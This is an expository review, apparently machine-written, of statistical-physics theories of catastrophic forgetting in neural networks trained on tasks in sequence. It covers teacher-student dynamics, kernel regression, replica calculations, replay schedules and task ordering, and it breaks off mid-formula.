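# Statistical-mechanics theories of forgetting in wide neural networks trained on one task after another

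## Sequential training, forgetting and the physics of large networks

Continual learning means training one neural network on several tasks in sequence, with no access to the data of earlier tasks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match the desired answers, called labels, on a set of examples. Since all the tasks adjust largely the same weights, learning a new task can undo changes that an earlier task needed. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when the damage is severe. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989 in the small connectionist networks of the time, calling it "catastrophic interference".

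In the early 2020s several groups began to calculate how much a network should forget, using methods that physicists had developed for magnets and other systems with many interacting parts. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026) present one of the broadest of these calculations in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, which covers deep networks and assumes very little about the data. They are partly interested in brains, which also learn one thing after another but forget far less. They take this as evidence that networks of neurons can in principle do better.

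### Measuring the damage

Suppose each task comes with P training examples. An example is a list x of D numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel) together with a label y, which in the simplest case is +1 for one class of images and −1 for the other. Write f_t for the function that the network computes once it has trained on tasks 1 to t. Forgetting of task s is then

F(t,s) = Σ (f_t(x) − y)² / Σ y²,

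where both sums run over the training examples of task s. A network that still gives every label exactly has F = 0. One that outputs 0 everywhere has F = 1, random guessing between +1 and −1 gives about 2, and a network that now gives the opposite answer to every example reaches 4.

F is a stricter measure than accuracy. If every output shrinks to a tenth of its proper size but keeps its sign, F is 0.81, even though the network still classifies every image correctly. F is also measured only on training examples. Karakida and Akaho (2021), in *Learning Curves for Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, instead measure error on new inputs from the old task, so their forgetting figures are not directly comparable with F.

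Earlier learning can also harm generalisation on a later task. This is called anterograde interference, after anterograde amnesia, the neurological term for a failure to form new memories. The usual measure is G(2,2), which is the test error on task 2 after the network has learned both tasks in order divided by the test error when it learns task 2 alone. A value of 1 means that task 1 made no difference, and a value below 1 means that it helped, which the literature calls positive transfer.

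How badly two tasks collide depends a good deal on the network's last layer. The networks in question mostly have L hidden layers of N neurons each. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The outputs of the last hidden layer, φ_1(x) to φ_N(x), are the features of the input x. A final set of weights a_1 to a_N, the readout, combines them into the network's answer:

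f(x) = (1/√N) Σ a_i φ_i(x).

In a single-head network, all tasks share this readout. A multi-head network has a separate readout for each task on top of the shared hidden layers, and it needs an outside signal to indicate the current task. If two tasks attach opposite labels to the same image, no single-head network can satisfy both, because one input yields one output. Two heads remove this conflict, but training on task 2 can still alter the features that the readout of task 1 depends on.

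### Permuted and split images

Most experiments build their task sequences from a standard collection of labelled images, usually MNIST, which contains handwritten digits in ten classes.

The permutation protocol creates different tasks by shuffling the pixels of the same images. In the preprint version of their work, Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025) randomly divide the ten digits into two groups, labelled +1 and −1. For each task they then draw a random rearrangement of pixels and apply it to every image in that task. The permutation ratio, which is the fraction of pixels shuffled, sets how different the tasks are. At 0 all tasks are identical, and at 100 per cent the whole image is scrambled. Researchers usually leave the first task unscrambled, but for long sequences Shan and colleagues scramble it too, so that every pair of tasks has the same statistical relation.

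The split protocol instead gives each task different classes. Task 1 might be 0 against 1 and task 2 might be 2 against 3, which limits MNIST to five tasks. Longer sequences need a dataset with more classes, such as EMNIST (62 classes of handwritten characters) or CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs). Shan and colleagues use P = 2000, but CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so they put four classes into each task and train the network to separate two from the other two. For experiments with two tasks, they also use a partial split. At a split ratio of 20 per cent, task 1 takes 60 per cent of its images from the first pair of digits and 40 per cent from the second, and task 2 has the reverse mixture.

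Permuted tasks thus require the same classification of the same pictures in a scrambled format, while split tasks introduce new pictures without changing the format. Both benchmarks are popular but artificial. Shan and colleagues computed their measures of task relation for these benchmarks and found that the sequences covered only part of the possible range.

### From many weights to a few averages

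A million weights connect two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons each, too many to follow individually through training. Physicists have the same problem with the molecules in a box of gas, so they work with pressure, volume and temperature instead. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, noting that the ideal gas law is accurate for real parcels of gas even though its derivation assumes infinitely many particles.

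The reason is much the same in both cases. An average over N roughly independent contributions fluctuates by an amount proportional to 1/√N, so if the fluctuation is 10 per cent with 100 neurons, it is 1 per cent with 10,000. As N goes to infinity, the average takes the same value for almost every random draw of the weights, and physicists call it self-averaging. Many theorists go further and believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, and every theory of forgetting in wide networks relies on some version of this belief. Simon and colleagues call it the Discretization Hypothesis and concede that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it.

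An order parameter is a single number, computed from averages over a large system, that is enough to predict the system's behaviour. The classic example is the Ising model of a magnet, with which *Detecting Phase Transitions from Data Using Generative Learning* also begins. The model's order parameter is the magnetisation, the average alignment of a huge number of atomic magnets. The magnetisation is zero above a critical temperature and becomes nonzero below it, when the material turns magnetic. This is a phase transition, an abrupt change in behaviour at a critical value of a control quantity such as temperature. The change is steep but smooth in a finite system and perfectly sharp only in an infinite one.

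Theorists of learning use "order parameter" a little more loosely. Shan and colleagues' order parameters measure how two tasks relate and can be computed from the two sets of training data. They describe the conditions that the network faces rather than the state it ends up in, so they correspond to the magnet's temperature rather than its magnetisation.

The physical approach estimates typical behaviour, whereas classical learning theory proves upper limits on the error, which can lie well above the errors that networks actually make. Karakida and Akaho describe the earlier bound for continual learning as conservative, because it adds up terms for the single tasks. The typical-case calculation gives a curve to compare with experiment, but it is less general. *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks* points out that this style of work requires choosing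 a specific model and doing a new calculation for each one.

### A temperature for weights

To average over weights, one needs a probability distribution on them. Statistical physics supplies the Gibbs distribution, in which the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy. For a network the energy E(Θ) is the training cost of the complete set of weights Θ, and

p(Θ) = exp(−βE(Θ)) / Z, with Z = ∫ exp(−βE(Θ)) dΘ.

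The partition function Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and β is the inverse temperature. At high temperature (small β), weight settings with high loss remain fairly likely. As β goes to infinity, the probability concentrates on the settings with the lowest loss.

A network with far more weights than examples has many settings that fit the data perfectly. In a toy version with output w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 and one training example, x = (1, 1) with label 1, every pair of weights with w_1 + w_2 = 1 fits, so the solutions form a line. With a mild penalty on large weights, scaled so that its effect persists as the temperature goes to zero, the Gibbs distribution becomes a bell curve along that line, centred on (½, ½). The theory then predicts averages over the line. Real networks train by gradient descent, which takes many small downhill steps and ends at one solution. Only simulations can show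 whether the Gibbs average describes that solution well.

For sequential learning, Shan and colleagues add a penalty of strength λ to the energy for moving the weights away from those reached on the previous task. The partition function Z for task 2 therefore depends on the weights reached on task 1. Predicting what the network does after both tasks requires averaging over the outcomes of task 1, and the quantity being averaged contains a factor 1/Z that varies with the outcome.

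### The replica method

Averages of 1/Z are hard to compute. Averages of Z, Z² or Z³ are often manageable, because Z² is simply the integral for two copies of the system side by side, and Z³ the integral for three. The replica method exploits this through the identity

1/Z = lim Z^(n−1) as n goes to 0.

This is trivially true for any single positive Z. The trick is to first compute the average of Z^(n−1) for whole numbers n, where Z^(n−1) describes n − 1 extra copies (replicas) of the system alongside the original. One then finds a formula for this average in terms of n and sets n to 0.

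For example, let Z be 1 or 4 with equal probability. The average of Z^(n−1) is (1 + 4^(n−1))/2, which gives 2.5 for n = 2, 8.5 for n = 3 and 32.5 for n = 4. At n = 0 the formula gives (1 + ¼)/2 = 0.625, which is the average of 1/Z. Averaging Z first and then inverting gives 1/2.5 = 0.4, which is more than a third too low. Averages of logarithms can be handled in the same way with the identity ln Z = lim (Z^n − 1)/n as n → 0.

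This step is not rigorous in general, because a function's values at whole numbers do not determine its values in between or at zero. For example, sin(πn)/(πn) is 0 at every positive whole number but tends to 1 as n goes to 0. Adding it to the formula above would leave every whole-number value the same but change the answer from 0.625 to 1.625. Nobody would add such a term in the toy case, but in a real calculation the formula in n usually comes from a large-system limit taken before, rather than after, n goes to 0, and sometimes from a guess about how the replicas resemble one another. Confidence in the results comes mostly from comparison with simulations, and the agreement is good for the simplest networks. Karakida and Akaho report that an earlier replica formula for learning a single task matched experiments closely even for small training sets, where its assumptions should fail.

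### Two measures of similarity between inputs

In very wide networks, the weights drop out of the final formulas, leaving a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of any two inputs x and x′. Two kernels are relevant here.

The first is the overlap of the two inputs' features in a network whose hidden weights are random:

K_GP(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ φ_i(x) φ_i(x′).

K_GP is called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel because the outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights follow a joint Gaussian distribution, with covariances proportional to K_GP.

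The second is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018. It is the overlap of the gradients of the output with respect to all the weights θ_j, hidden and readout alike:

K_NTK(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θ_j) (∂f(x′)/∂θ_j).

In plain words, it measures how far a small training step on x′ shifts the output for x.

The readout weights contribute exactly K_GP to the NTK, and the hidden weights contribute the rest. Both kernels have closed formulas for one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which depend on the angle between the inputs. For two inputs x and x′ of equal length at right angles, and random weights of equal variance in both layers, K_GP is 1/π, or about 32 per cent, of its value for identical inputs, and K_NTK is about 16 per cent of its corresponding value. These ratios describe forgetting in a simple case. If training on x′ raises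 the output there by 1, the output for the unrelated input x rises by 0.32 when only the readout learns, and by 0.16 when every layer learns in small steps.

With P training examples the same reasoning leads to kernel regression. The trained network's prediction is

f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)^(−1) Y,

where X stands for the training inputs, Y for their labels, K(x, X) for the list of similarities between x and each training input, and K(X, X) for the P × P table of similarities among the training inputs themselves. Under gradient descent in a suitable infinite-width limit, K is the NTK, once one averages out the random outputs that the network starts with. However many weights the network has, the calculation needs only a P × P matrix.

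### How large, and do the features move?

"Very large" can refer to different limits. In the infinite-width limit, the width N grows without bound while the number of examples P stays fixed. In the proportional limit, N and P grow together at a fixed ratio α = P/N, called the load. A task of 2,000 images on a network of width 100,000 has a load of 0.02, which is close to the infinite-width limit. At width 1,000 the load is 2, and only the proportional limit is a sensible description.

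The distinction can change the eigenvalues of a large random matrix. Suppose a table has P rows and N columns of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and a P × P matrix contains the dot product of every pair of rows, divided by N. As N grows, each diagonal entry tends to 1 and each other entry tends to 0. With P fixed, the matrix tends to the identity, whose eigenvalues are all 1. With P = N/4, the individual entries tend to the same values, but the many small errors together spread the eigenvalues between 0.25 and 2.25. Kernel regression inverts matrices of this kind, so the spread affects its predictions.

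In a multi-head network, each new task gets a fresh readout with N adjustable weights, which must satisfy P conditions, one for each example. When α is below 1, the readout can do this with the hidden layers frozen, so the network forgets nothing of the old task. When α is above 1, the hidden weights have to change. In the infinite-width limit α is 0, so a multi-head network can avoid forgetting whatever the tasks are.

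Whether the features move also depends on how one scales the output. With a factor of 1/√N in front of the readout, changing each of the N features by δ in the helpful direction shifts the output by about √N·δ. Fitting the data requires a shift of order 1, so δ need only be about 1/√N, which vanishes as the network widens. This kind of training, in which the output changes substantially but the features barely move, is called lazy. With a factor of 1/N instead, the same change shifts the output by only about δ, so the features have to move by a finite amount even at infinite width, and the training is called rich.

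Simon and colleagues show the contrast by repeating an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and co-workers. A network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate one with three, on two-dimensional inputs, and its output was scaled by 1/N and an adjustable multiplier. At a multiplier of 0.1, the hidden weights grew and lined up with the smaller network's three directions. At 30, they hardly moved, even though the error fell. Theories of feature learning usually write this multiplier as 1/γ0, so small γ0 means lazy training and large γ0 means rich training.

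Lazy networks are much easier to analyse, and Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that the fine-tuning of language models, a form of sequential training, takes place in a nearly lazy regime. They also stress that the lazy description leaves out feature learning and often overestimates how many examples a real network needs.

The solved models of continual learning differ in their learning rule and scaling. In models where a student network learns from two teachers, the student has a few hidden neurons and a very large input dimension D, trains by gradient descent one example at a time, and has features that move. Kernel theories such as Karakida and Akaho's describe an infinitely wide, lazy network trained by gradient descent to convergence. Shan and colleagues replace gradient descent with the Gibbs distribution. For networks with a shared readout, they take the infinite-width limit,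 where the features stay almost fixed. Dynamical mean-field theory keeps gradient descent and infinite width but scales the output so that features move. When two of these models give different predictions about whether a wider network forgets less, the difference may therefore come from the learning rule or the scaling rather than the width itself.

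## A small student network that learns from two teachers in turn

In 1995, David Saad and Sara Solla, and Michael Biehl and Holm Schwarze, published equations that track a small neural network's test error throughout training. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) extended them to two tasks in sequence. Training uses each example only once.

### The model and its overlaps

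A teacher is a fixed network with random weights that supplies the labels, and a student is a network that learns to imitate it. Each task has its own teacher. In the simplest case a teacher has one hidden unit, so the two teachers are

y₁(x) = g(b₁·x/√D) and y₂(x) = g(b₂·x/√D),

where b₁ and b₂ are lists of D weights and g(z) = erf(z/√2) is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The input x consists of D independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The student has two hidden units, enough to imitate both teachers perfectly:

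f(x) = Σ h_k g(w_k·x/√D).

The student is multi-head, with readout weights h_k for the first teacher and h′_k for the second.

The order parameters of this model are overlaps, which are scaled dot products between weight vectors:

- student with student: Q_kl = w_k·w_l/D
- student with each teacher: R_k = w_k·b₁/D and U_k = w_k·b₂/D
- teacher with teacher: V = b₁·b₂/D

If both teachers have unit length on this scale, V is the cosine of the angle between them and measures how similar the tasks are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). When teachers have several hidden units, R, U and V become matrices too, and each teacher also has a fixed matrix of overlaps among its own units.

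These few numbers are enough because the input affects the outputs only through the weighted sums w_k·x/√D, b₁·x/√D and b₂·x/√D. For Gaussian inputs these sums are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, and their covariances are exactly the overlaps. The test error on task 1, defined as half the mean squared difference between student and teacher, is therefore

ε₁ = 1/6 + (1/π) Σ h_k h_l arcsin[Q_kl / √((1+Q_kk)(1+Q_ll))] − (2/π) Σ h_k arcsin[R_k / √(2(1+Q_kk))].

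A student that outputs 0 everywhere has an error of 1/6. If one unit matches the teacher exactly (h = Q = R = 1) and the other contributes nothing, the three terms of the error are 1/6, 1/6 and −1/3, which sum to 0.

### From single updates to differential equations

After each example, gradient descent changes the hidden weights by

w_k → w_k − (η/√D) h_k g′(z_k) Δ x,

where η is the learning rate, z_k = w_k·x/√D is the weighted sum of unit k, and Δ is the student's output minus the label. Taking the dot product of both sides with b₁ and dividing by D shows that the overlap R_k changes by −(η/D) h_k g′(z_k) Δ z*, where z* = b₁·x/√D is the weighted sum of the teacher.

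This change is random, because x is random, but it is only of order 1/D. Over many steps the randomness averages out, just as it does in the sums over neurons in the previous section. If τ is the number of steps divided by D, then as D goes to infinity

dR_k/dτ = −η h_k ⟨g′(z_k) Δ z*⟩,

where the angle brackets denote an average over inputs. The equation for U_k is the same with the second teacher's weighted sum in place of z*. The equation for Q_kl has two terms of this kind and a third, proportional to η², which comes from the noise of learning from one example at a time. The readout weights in use follow dh_k/dτ = −η⟨Δ g(z_k)⟩.

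All of these averages are over Gaussian variables whose covariances are the overlaps, so the right-hand sides depend only on the overlaps and readout weights. The system is therefore closed, meaning that it requires no further information about the weights. The averages have exact formulas for the S-shaped g but not for ReLU units, so Lee, Goldt and Saxe rely on simulations for the latter.

With two hidden units and D = 10,000, the student has 20,000 hidden weights, but the theory tracks only eleven numbers: three distinct values of Q, two of R, two of U and four readout weights. When the teacher changes, Δ becomes the error on the second task, h_k is frozen and h′_k begins training. The overlaps continue from their current values, and the formula for ε₁ still gives the error on the first task. Simulated networks of this size stayed within about 1 per cent of the theoretical curves, which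 matches the expected fluctuation of 1/√D.

The calculation requires fresh examples, because the student's weights would already depend on a reused example and the Gaussian argument would fail. Fresh examples also make training error and test error coincide, so Lee, Goldt and Saxe define forgetting as the rise in ε₁ since the switch, without the normalisation in F(t,s).

### Intermediate similarity is worst

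In the main experiment, the student trained on the first teacher for a million steps, until its error was decaying exponentially, and then switched to the second. With unrelated teachers (V = 0), the error on task 1 did not rise at first, then rose moderately. With identical teachers (V = 1), the error rose sharply and then largely recovered. Forgetting was much greater at intermediate values of V.

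Vinay Ramasesh, Ethan Dyer and Maithra Raghu had reported this hump in 2020 for deep networks that classify photographs. Lee, Goldt and Saxe also reproduced it in a network of eight ReLU units, which learned to tell T-shirts from high heels and then trained on a blend of that task and a second one that used another pair of clothing classes. Forgetting was worst when the blend was about halfway between the two tasks.

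Just after the switch, students learned the second task faster if their two teachers were similar. All the students then reached a plateau, and only those with nearly unrelated teachers escaped it during the experiment. A student with random initial weights would have learned the second teacher without difficulty, so this is a severe case of anterograde interference.

In ReLU students, the hump appeared soon after the switch but disappeared with further training, after which more similar teachers always meant less forgetting. The fast initial forgetting for similar teachers also disappeared when the student had not fully learned the first task before the switch.

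V measures only how similar the two teachers' hidden features are, but tasks can also differ in their readouts. For example, sorting digits into odd and even and sorting them into small and large could use the same features with different readouts. Counting blue squares and counting red circles needs different features but could use the same readout. To separate feature similarity from readout similarity, Lee, Goldt and Saxe simulated networks with up to 1,000 hidden units, 15-dimensional inputs and an output scaled by 1/N. These results are only numerical because the small set of differential equations no longer applies in this limit.

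Immediately after the switch, the speed of transfer depended roughly on the sum of feature similarity and readout similarity, but forgetting was faster when the readouts were similar. The maximum forgetting after the switch was lowest when the teachers had unrelated features and identical readouts. By the end of training, forgetting was lowest for identical tasks, because the student had recovered from the initial disturbance. Forgetting was usually greatest at an intermediate value of one kind of similarity when the other was held fixed.

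### Re-using a hidden unit or waking an idle one

In *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022) trace the hump to what individual hidden units do. After the first task, one unit of the two-unit student has aligned with the first teacher and the other is almost inactive. The student can then learn the second teacher by turning the first unit towards it (re-use), by bringing the other unit into use (activation), or both. Only activation preserves performance on the first task.

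Similarity between the teachers favours re-use because it makes the specialised unit's new readout weight grow faster. Gradient descent changes a hidden unit in proportion to its readout weight, and the new readout weights start near zero. The specialised unit's new weight initially grows at a rate of η(2/π) arcsin(V/2), which is 0 for V = 0, 0.16η for V = 0.5 and η/3 for V = 1. With unrelated teachers, the specialised unit therefore changes very little at first, which leaves time for the idle unit to learn the second task instead.

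Re-use does less damage to the first task when the two teachers are more similar. Suppose the specialised unit turns all the way to the second teacher while its old readout weight stays at 1. The error formula then gives ε₁ = 1/3 − (2/π) arcsin(V/2), which is 0.33 for V = 0, 0.17 for V = 0.5 and 0 for V = 1. Forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity because there is little re-use when the tasks are unrelated, and re-use does no lasting damage when they are identical.

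Lee and colleagues confirmed these tendencies by following Q through the switch. As V increased, the specialised unit moved away from its old position faster and the idle unit grew more slowly. They also trained a two-layer network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, and measured each unit's importance by how much the test error rose when they silenced it. One or two units dominated the first task, and the more similar the second task was, the more it tended to depend on the same units.

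The explanation helps predict which remedies work. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a variant of the perturbation penalty λ that penalises changes more heavily for weights that mattered more to the old task. A stronger penalty pushes the student towards activation, and the learning curves for all similarities nearly coincided at the highest strength tested, 10,000. Replay, which mixes examples from the old task into the new training, worked far better than EWC for very similar or unrelated tasks. It did worse at intermediate similarity, even when every second example came from the old task. Wiping the network and learning both tasks from scratch worked better there, an effect that Lee and colleagues call catastrophic slowing.

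This account assumes that one unit specialises. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that this depends on the initial weights. In a linear network with two hidden units, the difference between a unit's squared readout weight and the squared length of its input weight vector stays constant during training, and the unit with the larger difference learns faster. If its lead is big enough, it fits the data before the other unit has begun to learn. By choosing the initial weights, Jarvis and colleagues made ReLU students specialise and kept students with S-shaped activation functions from doing so. Earlier work had associated these functions with the opposite outcomes. Without specialisation, forgetting no longer eased off as the tasks became very different, so the hump disappeared. Specialisation also made EWC more effective.

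The result that forgetting is worst at intermediate task similarity therefore applies to networks with specialised units, and a practitioner would need to check for specialisation before relying on it.

### A linear student without hidden units

Asanuma, Takagi and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, solved a simpler model at about the same time. Their student has no hidden layer. It outputs the dot product of the input with a single weight vector, which both tasks share. The model is simpler, but it separates two kinds of similarity that V does not separate. Input similarity r is the fraction of input dimensions that each task uses. It lies between 0.5 and 1, and the two tasks share a fraction 2r − 1 of all dimensions. Weight similarity q is the cosine of the angle between the two teachers' weight vectors.

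Training on task 2 replaces the student's weights with the second teacher's in the shared dimensions and leaves the first task's other dimensions alone. For teachers of equal (unit) length and inputs of variance σ², the error on task 1 therefore ends at

ε₁ = σ²(2r − 1)(1 − q).

For r = 0.8, q = 0.3 and σ² = 0.8, one of the cases that Asanuma and colleagues simulated, this gives an error of 0.336 on task 1. A student that outputs 0 everywhere would do slightly better, with an error of 0.32. But the student still retains some of what it learned from task 1, since a student that started from zero weights and learned only task 2 would have an error of 0.416 on task 1.

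The learning rate does not appear in the formula for the final error and affects only the path to it. If ηrσ² is between 1 and 2, the error on task 1 overshoots its final value and then comes back down, so longer training on the new task recovers some of the lost performance on task 1. If ηrσ² is above 2, training diverges.

Forgetting in this model always rises with the overlap of the inputs and falls with the similarity of the teachers, so neither produces a hump alone. But if a single parameter c controls both, with 2r − 1 = q = c, forgetting is proportional to c(1 − c), which is largest at c = ½. In the image experiments, blending two datasets changes the inputs and the labels together, as Lee and colleagues point out. A hump in those experiments is therefore weaker evidence that the network re-uses hidden units than a hump in the teacher-student model, where the inputs have the same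 distribution for both tasks. The measurements of unit importance are better evidence of re-use.

### The best time to revise

A few exact equations describe the whole course of training, so one can calculate the best training schedule rather than guess it. *Optimal Protocols for Continual Learning via Statistical Physics and Control Theory* (Mori, Sarao Mannelli and Mignacco, 2025) does this for replay. The two-unit student first learns task 1 almost perfectly. It then has a fixed amount of further training, τ = 25 (500,000 examples for D = 20,000), to learn task 2 without losing task 1. The schedule determines which task supplies each example, and the best schedule gives the lowest average error on both tasks at the end.

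The calculation uses Pontryagin's maximum principle, from control theory. Each overlap and readout weight gets a companion variable, which measures how much a small change in that quantity now would alter the final error. Starting from a guessed schedule, Mori and colleagues solve the overlap equations forwards in time and the companion equations backwards from the end of training. They then use the companion variables to pick, at each moment, the task that should reduce the final error most, and repeat the process until the schedule stops changing. This is manageable for a few smooth quantities but would be impractical for 40,000 noisy weights. The resulting schedule is not guaranteed to be the best possible, because the principle is a necessary condition for an optimum but not a sufficient one.

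The resulting schedules begin with a focus phase, in which the student trains only on the new task. It then trains on a mix of both tasks in a revision phase, which starts roughly when the error on the new task has fallen to the level of the error on the old one. Random mixing during the revision phase did about as well as the optimal sequence, but spreading the same proportion of old examples over the whole period did clearly worse.

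Under the optimal schedule, the effect of similarity reverses: the average error is lowest at an intermediate similarity, around V = 0.3. Replay keeps the two units specialised, which removes the original cause of the hump. For less similar tasks, the new task takes longer to learn and leaves less time for revision. For more similar ones the readouts become the bottleneck, because each head has to stop using the unit that belongs to the other task, and two nearly identical units are hard to tell apart. The time this takes is

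τ = 3π / (η(π − 6 arcsin(V/2))).

At η = 1, the time is 3 for V = 0, 4.2 for V = 0.3, and 27.6 for V = 0.9, which is longer than the whole training period of 25.

Mori and colleagues also optimised the learning rate together with the schedule. The best rate falls steeply during the focus phase, then jumps between two curves, one for each task, as training alternates between them. Optimising both together beat every other schedule they tried in the model, including plain mixing with a tuned exponential or power-law decay of the learning rate.

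In tests on real images, the simplified recipe of focus followed by random mixing gave the best overall results on Fashion-MNIST across different amounts of new data. Training without replay was best when the new task was small, and plain mixing caught up when it was large, while the recipe adapted to both cases. The gains on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, were modest, so the qualitative advice carries over to real data better than the size of the benefit does. During training on CIFAR-10, the recipe's loss was up to 3 per cent lower than that of the alternatives, though for a stretch it was higher than that of plain mixing by less than 0.5 per cent.

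*A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues, 2026) adapts the equations to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a newer method commonly used to fine-tune large models. LoRA freezes the existing weights and learns a small correction built from a few directions, the number of which is called the rank. In a student with ten hidden units, LoRA preserved much more of the first task than ordinary training and reached a similar error on the second. A higher rank helped the second task only until the correction could represent all of the teacher's features, but forgetting kept growing as the rank rose. Freezing the hidden units that mattered most to the first task sharply reduced forgetting, which fits the re-use explanation.

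Marchetta and colleagues also find that interference peaks at intermediate similarity in students that have not yet specialised when the task switches. This fits less well with the findings of Jarvis and colleagues. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they use different students and different updates on the second task, but the link between specialisation and the hump may be looser than it first appeared.

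### Which task should come first?

With more than two tasks, their order matters as well. Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, derive rules for it in another linear model. A short list of hidden causes s, the latent factors, generates both the inputs and the targets of each task through random matrices: x = As and y = Bs. The matrices of different tasks are correlated. A table C_in lists the correlation between the A matrices of every pair of tasks, and C_out does the same for the B matrices. The network is a single matrix that learns each task to convergence. When the inputs have many more dimensions than s, the total error on all tasks at the end is, on average,

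‖C_out^(1/2) (I − (I + C_up)^(−1) C_in)‖²,

where C_up is the part of C_in above the diagonal and the double bars mean the sum of squared entries. C_up depends on which tasks come earlier, so the error depends on the order.

For two tasks with input correlation c and output correlation ρ, the formula reduces to c²(1 + c² − 2ρc), which is entirely error on the first task. If the outputs depend on the latent factors in the same way (ρ = 1), this is c²(1 − c)², which is zero at c = 0 and c = 1 and peaks at c = ½. Here too, a peak appears without any hidden units, because changing c alters both how much the inputs overlap and how well one set of weights fits both tasks.

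For longer sequences, Li and Hiratani calculated how a small change in the similarity of each pair of tasks affects the error. With seven moderately similar tasks, making the first two more alike increases the final error, while making the first and last more alike reduces it. It follows that the least typical tasks should come first and the most typical last, and that neighbouring tasks should be dissimilar.

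The rules can be counterintuitive. When five tasks form a chain from A to E, each similar mainly to its neighbours, training on them in chain order is among the worst of the 120 possible orders, even though it looks like a sensible curriculum. The order A, E, C, D, B is among the best. The error differs about sevenfold between the best and worst orders.

Li and Hiratani then tested the rules on sequences of two-class image tasks from Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using nonlinear networks with two or three layers. They estimated the similarity between tasks by training a network on one and measuring its error on another. Both rules outperformed their reverse orderings and random ordering. In the linear model, however, putting typical tasks last did not reliably help when the average similarity was low. The rules also require data from every task in advance, so they cannot be used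 when tasks arrive unannounced.

### Few units and one hidden layer

The overlap equations give little information about the effects of width. They hold for any fixed number of hidden units, but most of the results above come from students with two. The number of overlaps grows with the square of N, so a student with 1,000 units would have 500,500 distinct entries in Q alone, too many for a simple description. The simulations with up to 1,000 units did not test how forgetting changes with width. This setup also has no load α to vary, because the student trains on each example only once and so has no fixed training set of size P.

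The equations do not cover networks with more than one hidden layer. The Gaussian argument works because every hidden unit receives a weighted sum of the raw inputs. Units in a second hidden layer would receive sums of the nonlinear outputs of a few first-layer units, and these sums are not Gaussian. If the first layer is very wide, the sums become Gaussian again. The order parameters for deep, wide networks compare the training data of the two tasks rather than individual weight vectors.

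## Infinitely wide networks with fixed features: kernel regression from task to task

In an infinitely wide, lazy network of any depth, the output is effectively a linear function of the weights:

f(x) = f_0(x) + g(x)·(θ − θ_0).

Here θ_0 is the vector of initial weights, and g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, evaluated at θ_0. The NTK is K(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′). Since g stays fixed, the same kernel applies to every task in a sequence.

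### Each task corrects the previous function

Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, used this linearity to write continual learning as a chain of kernel regressions. Training on task n starts from the function f_(n−1) that the earlier tasks left behind. Gradient descent on the squared error moves the weights only along the gradients g(x_i) of the training inputs, so the total change in the weights is a sum Σ c_i g(x_i). This changes the output at any input x by Σ c_i K(x, x_i). To fit task n exactly, the change at the training inputs X_n must equal the residual, which is the gap between the labels Y_n and the current outputs f_(n−1)(X_n). Solving for the numbers c_i gives

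f_n(x) = f_(n−1)(x) + K(x, X_n) K(X_n, X_n)^(−1) [Y_n − f_(n−1)(X_n)].

The network therefore learns only what it does not already predict, and the factor K(x, X_n) spreads the correction to all other inputs, including those of earlier tasks. Adding a perturbation penalty λ replaces K(X_n, X_n) with K(X_n, X_n) + λI, where I is the identity matrix. This makes the corrections smaller, but the network no longer fits the new task exactly. Shan and colleagues' Gibbs theory gives a similar update.

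For example, suppose that each task has one training example and that the inputs, x₁ and x₂, are orthogonal and have equal length. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, K(x₁, x₂) is then about 16 per cent of K(x₁, x₁). If the network initially outputs 0 and x₁ has the label 1, then after task 1 the output is 1 at x₁ and 0.16 at x₂. If x₂ has the label −1, the residual is −1.16. Correcting it lowers the output at x₁ by 0.19, to 0.81, so F(2,1) is 0.03. If x₂ has the label 1 instead, the output at x₁ rises to 1.13, so there is a little forgetting even though the labels agree.

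Training on all the tasks together amounts to inverting the full kernel matrix, which contains the similarity between every pair of examples. Karakida and Akaho show that sequential training inverts the same matrix with zeros in every block that would make the coefficients for an earlier task depend on a later one. Li and Hiratani (2026), in *Implicit Target Shift in Online Learning*, find the same one-way structure when a network trains on one example at a time. They prove that the result is identical to joint regression on the wrong labels, with each new example shifting the effective labels of earlier ones in proportion to both its similarity to them and the network's error on it.

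Training on altered labels can therefore reproduce the joint solution exactly, but computing those labels requires all the future data. Li and Hiratani tested an approximation that needs no future data. It outperformed ordinary training on the true labels in task sequences built from CIFAR-10 and from CORe50, a collection of object images.

### Shared directions in weight space

Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, break the leakage into separate factors. Stack the gradients g(x) of a task's inputs into a table with one row for each example and one column for each weight. Its singular value decomposition, U S Vᵀ, consists of three parts:

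- the columns of V are directions in weight space
- the diagonal matrix S contains the task's sensitivity to a movement along each of them
- U translates those movements back into outputs for individual examples

With r = Y_2 − f_1(X_2) for the residual, training on task 2 changes the outputs on task 1 by

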